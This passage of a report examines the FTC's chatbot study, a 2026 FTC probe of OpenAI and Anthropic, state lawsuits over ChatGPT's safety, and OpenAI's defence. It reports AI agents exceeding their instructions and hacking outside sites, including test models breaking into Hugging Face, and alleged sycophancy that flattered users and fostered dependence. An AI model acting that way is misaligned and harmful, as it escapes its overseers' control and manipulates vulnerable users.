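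But these records would contain little about what happened to Adam himself. The FTC would probably see a date and an age group in place of a name, and if OpenAI had recorded his age wrongly, his messages would appear in the wrong group. The FTC also did not ask for evidence about his earlier suicidal thoughts, what the people around him knew, or whether a different reply would have changed the outcome. Those facts bear on causation, and the parties would have to establish them through the full transcripts, medical evidence and witnesses. A study is better suited to showing how often a type of failure occurs across millions of users, which a single lawsuit can rarely do.

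### Confidentiality and other limits

The public may never see most of this material. The FTC promised to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, and it generally has to give a company ten days' notice before disclosing a submission the company has marked confidential. The Raines therefore cannot count on the study for evidence and would need to get OpenAI's records through their own case.

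The order also limits what the FTC can learn about individual users by excluding information that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, a federal law protecting private messages, bars companies from disclosing. Companies covered by that law must not reveal users' conversations beyond what the FTC specifically requested. The FTC requested representative samples of outputs on certain subjects, and its definition of an output includes full transcripts and chat histories, so it could see some complete conversations. The order doesn't guarantee that Adam's would be among them.

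What the FTC learns also depends on how each company interprets the requests. The order defines a "negative impact" as "any actual or potential adverse effect" related to a chatbot's output, use or design, so companies have little room to leave out a known harm. But a company that never looked for a harm may have no records of it. Companies can also ask FTC staff to narrow a request, and they can withhold legally privileged documents. False reports can bring penalties, which makes the answers more credible than voluntary statements. Even a damning report would not oblige OpenAI to adopt any of the safeguards the Raines want.

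The FTC's study also omits several companies whose main product is companionship. The agency did not send orders to Nomi AI, Replika or Chai AI, even though all three had received the multistate letter and Meador cited the Nomi chatbot. Ferguson later told MLex (2026) that the FTC had chosen the companies "very selectively" because it did not want the study to last forever. This selection should make for a faster report.

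### Congress's requests and the wait for a report

On 21 October 2025, California's U.S. senators, Adam Schiff and Alex Padilla, asked Ferguson to broaden the study. Citing the *New York Times*, their letter recounted Adam's death in detail and stated as fact much of what Meador had called alleged. They wrote that Adam and ChatGPT had discussed his mental health and suicide plans more than 3,000 times.

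The order already covered much of what they wanted, including information on crisis safeguards, parental controls, marketing to children and features that prolong use. They referred to an "upcoming review" and cited the Bloomberg article, which appeared a week before the orders, so they may not have been working from the final text. They also wanted companies to report safety failures to independent bodies and face penalties for failing to protect minors, neither of which a 6(b) study can impose.

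The senators' most original proposal was to ask companies for data on heavy users, especially teenagers, whom their systems had flagged for self-harm and who then "abruptly stopped using the service". The order has no equivalent request. The data would be a crude way to look for deaths that nobody had connected to a chatbot, since people also stop because they recover, change accounts or lose interest. But it would identify cases worth examining, and only the companies can compile it. The senators asked for a briefing by 31 October. Neither they nor the FTC appears to have published an account of one.

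Other members of Congress asked the FTC to look beyond teenagers. In February, Scott and Gillibrand (2026), who lead the Senate's committee on aging, welcomed the study and raised the risks to older adults and people with disabilities. The resolution mentions the elderly as a vulnerable group, but the order puts everyone aged 25 or over into one category, so the figures will not show whether a 75-year-old uses a chatbot differently from a 30-year-old. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 12 March also supported the study and urged action against companies that make unfair or deceptive claims about toys with AI chatbots.

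In June 2026, nine months after the orders, Ferguson told MLex that the companies were cooperating and that data was "already arriving". This suggests at least some answers came in well after the original 45 days. He expected to publish a report in 2027, which would be quick, since he said a 6(b) study usually takes about five years. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings from the study or brought a case based on it.

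Ferguson wanted to study the market before bringing cases. "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement," he said, though he expressed respect for Florida's decision to sue OpenAI that month. He planned to rely on existing law against deception, unfairness and false advertising. He thought the companies' answers would show what consumers expect from chatbots, which would help the FTC judge whether the companies' claims are false.

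That approach fits the Raines' allegation that OpenAI misrepresented GPT-4o as safe. It is less useful against a chatbot that is harmful by design but comes with accurate warnings. The FTC could still call such a design unfair, but under Ferguson it has mostly brought AI cases about deception. In December 2025, it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI tool people had used to write fake reviews, because it considered the original complaint an undue burden on innovation.

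### The separate investigation of 2026

Ferguson did not apply his preference for studying first to every risk from AI. On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. The agency had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also involved METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

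The news followed a series of security incidents. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) described companies' disclosures that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026), the investigation was already under way by then, so that disclosure cannot have prompted it but may have widened it. The FTC has not publicly said what prompted the investigation.

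On 14 October, the agency sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each ran to more than 50 pages and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a person familiar with the matter (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking into potential consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies, which the spokesperson did not name, had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to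 change the design of its models.

None of these reports describes child safety, suicide or companion chatbots as part of the investigation. The choice of companies also suggests a different focus. Anthropic was not among the seven companies in the chatbot study, and an inquiry into children's use of companions would probably include Character Technologies or Meta from the start. OpenAI is the only company known to have received both a 6(b) order and a civil investigative demand.

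Some overlap is still possible. Documents about OpenAI's safeguards and marketing could include what it told parents about ChatGPT, and the FTC could act against misleading claims about teenagers' safety under the same law as misleading claims about cybersecurity. Whether it can use these demands to do so depends on their exact wording, which the agency has not published.

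## The states that sued in 2026 and OpenAI's defence

State attorneys general began suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety while the FTC was still collecting answers for its study. Florida sued first, in June 2026, and ten more states had followed by 17 November. Seven of the 11 had already signed a second joint letter to the industry, which was far more specific than the multistate letter of August 2025.

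### The letter of December 2025

On 9 December 2025, 42 state attorneys general (2025) wrote to the same 13 companies as in August, including OpenAI. Jennings signed for Delaware, but Bonta did not for California. The letter was about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning replies that flatter users or mislead them. The attorneys general asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to 16 changes.

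They had cited no statute in August, but now they listed duties to warn users of risks, keep defective products off the market, avoid unfair or deceptive practices, and protect children's privacy online. They added that giving mental health advice without a license is illegal, an argument the Raines also make. They also cited a criminal case, *Commonwealth v. Carter*, in which Massachusetts's highest court upheld the conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. The defendant in that case was a person, so it does not settle whether a company can be guilty of a crime because of its chatbot's replies.

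The attorneys general also explained how a chatbot can become too agreeable. Developers commonly train models using people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People tend to reward answers that match what they already believe, so giving those ratings too much weight can lead a model to validate a user's doubts or encourage rash decisions. As evidence that the industry understood this, the letter cites OpenAI's acknowledgment that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI published the acknowledgment on 2 May 2025, three weeks after Adam Raine died, so it is better evidence of what the company knew afterwards than of what it knew while he was using ChatGPT.

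Adam appears in the letter only as a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide. The attorneys general listed his death among nine kinds of harm, along with other deaths, poisonings and hospitalizations for psychosis. Their source was an NPR report, not the Raines' complaint.

Several of the attorneys general's demands resemble the injunction the Raines want, including independent audits, warnings that stay on the screen while a person types, and a published policy on when to tell parents or the police about a user's talk of self-harm. Other demands would change more about how the companies operate. The attorneys general wanted companies to separate safety decisions from revenue decisions, make named executives responsible for harmful outputs, publish test results before each release, and recall any product whose dangerous replies they could not stop.

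The letter's weakest part is its definition of a delusional output, which covers anything "false or likely to mislead the user". Every chatbot makes mistakes, so no company could honestly promise to prevent all such outputs. The companies also had no legal duty to accept the 16 demands. The attorneys general could only warn that failing to add safeguards might break their states' laws, and then sue.

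### From investigation to lawsuits

Some states were preparing to sue by the spring. On 29 April 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) asked for permission to hire a private law firm, Kibler Fowler & Cave, to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue it. The office recommended a contingent fee, which the firm would take from whatever the state recovers. This lets a small state investigate and sue a very large company without paying its lawyers upfront, though it also gives those lawyers a reason to seek large sums.

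Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June. Eleven days later, a coalition of state attorneys general served the company with a subpoena. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) put their number at 42, as many as had signed the December letter, though not necessarily the same officials. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quoted the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported that they wanted documents on sycophancy, efforts to keep users engaged, health data, advertising, and the company's dealings with minors and older people.

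| Filed in 2026 | State | Attorney general's party | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida | Republican | ChatGPT's safety, especially for minors |
| 14 October | Arizona | Democratic | ChatGPT's safety and OpenAI's claims about it |
| 14 October | Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | Republican | The same |
| 23 October | Texas | Republican | Harmful advice and addictiveness to children |
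| 16 November | California | Democratic | Testing of autonomous AI agents |
| 17 November | Oregon | Democratic | Danger to children and misleading claims to parents |

The eight suits of 14 October were a joint effort. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states shared the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints were identical, but each state sued in its own courts. Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general, said this let each attorney general use their own state's consumer fraud law. Mike Hilgers, Nebraska's attorney general, wanted Nebraska parents on the jury that decides what harm the state suffered (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Suing separately also puts pressure on OpenAI, which has to defend similar claims in many courts at once and could win in one and lose in another.

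The attorneys general did not want to wait for Congress. Kris Kobach of Kansas said its members had introduced more than 150 bills on the subject, most of which had not even received a committee vote. He called it "foolish" to delay while more people were harmed.

The states suing OpenAI had also just seen a similar strategy succeed against Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to a settlement over children's safety. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts that settlement at $18 billion. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) says the states' consumer protection approach won $942 million from Meta, which may refer to a separate award or to part of the settlement. Either sum would encourage other attorneys general to try the same approach, but a settlement does not decide any legal question, so the states have no ruling from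 it to rely on against OpenAI.

The coalition suing OpenAI is much smaller and more partisan than the group of 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023. Bird described her group as bipartisan, but on 14 October its only Democrat was Kris Mayes of Arizona. Even after Oregon sued, nine of the 11 attorneys general with cases over ChatGPT were Republicans. This is weak evidence that Democrats are less worried, because many of them signed the December letter and some may be waiting for the results of the June subpoena. Outside the United States, the Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI in September.

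Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes a similar consumer protection case against both Sam Altman and the company. Oregon's action, in Multnomah County, stands out for its size, at $2.035 billion. Announcing it, Attorney General Dan Rayfield accused OpenAI of "putting profits ahead of children's safety" (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). Oregon's consumer protection statute allows penalties of up to $25,000 per willful violation. At that rate the sum would correspond to 81,400 violations, though the state may have calculated it differently.

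### What the states allege

The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They challenge explicit statements, such as assurances to parents and descriptions of the chatbot as trustworthy and reliable. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states that sued in October also consider less direct signals misleading, including OpenAI's nonprofit origins, a pledge of computing power for safety research that the company allegedly did not keep, and age ratings that presented the app as suitable for children of 12 or 13.

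The states also argue that OpenAI knew better. They cite warnings from whistleblowers and others inside the company, and say it hurried from one model to the next without enough testing. At the announcement in Iowa, Bird quoted a recent interview in which Altman said "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. That remark is about what risks society should tolerate and does not show that he knew of a particular defect in ChatGPT. The internal warnings would be much stronger evidence if the states can produce them.

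Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states also allege OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. The alleged results include reinforced delusions, dangerous medical advice, and encouragement to self-harm or violence. This is close to the Raines' theory of dependency, but the states apply it to users in general.

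The last main allegation is that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. This may be the easiest to prove, because it does not depend on what ChatGPT told anyone or whether a reply caused harm. The states also cite AI agents that acted outside their developers' control as evidence of poor safeguards. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests agents.

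### Florida's complaint

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page about parental controls, which describes ChatGPT as "Built with safety in mind", News From The States reported. The first numbered paragraph reads, in full, "Not so." OpenAI had announced those controls a week after the Raines sued. Nine months later, Florida used the company's description of them as its leading example of deception.

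Florida's objection is partly that the controls are optional, since a child can use ChatGPT without them. The state also says OpenAI advertised that children's conversations could stay hidden from their parents and gave parents no way to ask to see them, according to *Florida Files First-in-the-Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, an announcement by the state's law firm, Keller Postman. OpenAI could reply that some privacy is good for teenagers, who may not ask for help if their parents can read every word. But that would defend the policy without answering the charge that parents misunderstood how much protection they were getting.

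Florida uses Adam Raine's death to illustrate "the danger to minors", according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Adam lived in California, so Florida cannot recover anything for his death and can only use it as evidence of what ChatGPT might do to a child in Florida. As further evidence of danger, the state cites the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University.

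Florida's ten counts include negligence and strict liability, which make its task harder because, unlike deception, they normally require proof that the product caused harm. On these counts, Florida could face the same dispute over causation as the Raines.

The orders Florida wants mostly concern marketing and data. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists bans on presenting ChatGPT as safe and on collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent. Florida also wants the court to declare OpenAI's sale and promotion of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms the public at large. EPIC's list does not include the Raines' demand that ChatGPT end conversations about suicide methods.

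The states that sued in October want more direct control over the product. They are asking courts to make OpenAI change how ChatGPT operates, as well as pay penalties and damages. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). Some of the states also want to restrict AI models that improve themselves unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. A judge may find it hard to connect that demand to a misleading statement about a chatbot, and there is no agreed test for alignment.

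Iowa's petition also cites private suits by parents. Some, probably including the Raines, allege that ChatGPT encouraged their child's suicide, and others say it told their teenage son that a fatal combination of drugs was safe. Oregon's announcement describes a chatbot that gives children instructions for suicide and writes suicide notes. Those details resemble the Raines' allegations, but Oregon attributes them to studies.

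### California and Delaware

Bonta and Jennings cited Adam's death to OpenAI's board in September 2025 but have not sued over it. Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). His case is about the cyberattack on Hugging Face and how OpenAI tests its models, not about teenagers and ChatGPT. The October 2025 memorandum of understanding left him free to bring it.

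Bonta is relying partly on the Unfair Competition Law, the same statute the Raines invoke. He alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested its models under strict control. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. A year earlier, Bonta had called Altman "authentically committed" to fixing the problems with ChatGPT.

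Delaware does not appear to have sued OpenAI. Jennings's department served the company with an investigative subpoena after the Hugging Face attack, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI's best argument is that ChatGPT is no longer the product that Adam Raine used. In August 2026, the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter defaults on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content. Users whom OpenAI identifies as 13 to 17 get it automatically, without a parent having to turn it on, which partly answers Florida's complaint about optional controls.

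OpenAI (2026) described the other features in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 28 August. Families can set quiet hours and study hours, teenagers see reminders to take a break, and parents can get notifications in high-risk situations. OpenAI has also published rules that prohibit its models from having romantic conversations with users under 18, encouraging emotional dependence in them, or claiming to be human or sentient. The Raines say GPT-4o encouraged this kind of dependence in their son.

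OpenAI also presents memory as a protection, saying that remembering earlier conversations helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and recognize worrying patterns. The Raines list memory among the features they say made Adam dependent. Both can be right, since a chatbot that remembers a teenager's despair can use it to respond more carefully or to seem like a closer friend. But OpenAI's argument raises the awkward question of why, as his parents allege, its systems never ended Adam's conversations.

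OpenAI also told Newsom that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. This figure supports OpenAI's view that cutting teenagers off would do harm. It is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT is safe for them, because a teenager can use it for both homework and emotional support in the same week.

OpenAI's letter supports SB 1119, a California bill on companion chatbots and children. The bill's requirements include determining users' ages, assessing risks before a product reaches young people, undergoing independent audits, providing parental tools and crisis support, and limiting targeted advertising. Several of these match earlier demands by the Raines or the attorneys general, so OpenAI's support makes it harder for the company to call such measures impractical. Its support is not an admission that it broke existing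 law. The letter predates Newsom's decision on the bill, so it shows OpenAI's position, but not what California law now requires.

OpenAI likes that the bill treats AI differently from social media. The distinction matters in court because the states are using much the same approach they used against Meta. If a chatbot is mainly a tool for learning, long conversations are not necessarily a sign of addiction. The states answer that flattery and imitation of human feeling keep people talking, just as a social media feed keeps them scrolling. OpenAI's internal research on engagement would be the best evidence of which description is right.

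After the October suits, OpenAI said that "no system can be perfect" and that it already had protections that many competitors lacked. It called for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". This is a fair point, because an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, and a teenager could move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. But consumer protection law already applies to those competitors, and a company cannot usually excuse its own misleading claims by showing that others are worse.

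The states reply that the safeguards are too easy to get around and do not fix the underlying problem. Rayfield said OpenAI had "failed to meaningfully fix" a platform it knew was harming children. The timing also counts against OpenAI, because the version for teenagers arrived almost four years after ChatGPT became available in November 2022. The teen version's automatic protections also depend on OpenAI recognizing that a user is a teenager.

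Safeguards added late can still help OpenAI in court. A judge has less reason to order changes that a company has already made, and rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using later improvements to prove that the earlier product was negligently designed. The safeguards do much less to protect OpenAI from penalties for what it told consumers before adding them.

OpenAI may have a better defense against some of the deception claims. Courts often treat vague praise of a product as ordinary sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on. "Built with safety in mind" is fairly vague, and it could be literally true of parental controls. Florida will have a stronger case if it can identify a specific assurance, such as a claim about how reliably ChatGPT handles talk of suicide, and show that OpenAI's own tests contradicted it.

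Whether consumer protection law covers a chatbot's answers is a separate question. The December letter cites an early decision in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's lawsuit over the suicide of her 14-year-old son in Florida. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including one under the same Florida statute that the state now invokes against OpenAI. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The decision only allowed the case to continue, and state courts do not have to follow it.

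The states could win without a court settling that question, because much of their case concerns what OpenAI told consumers. If a court decided that the First Amendment or Section 230 protects ChatGPT's replies, the claims about dangerous answers might well fail, but the states could still challenge false statements in OpenAI's advertising. As of early December 2026, none of the 11 suits over ChatGPT appears to have reached trial.
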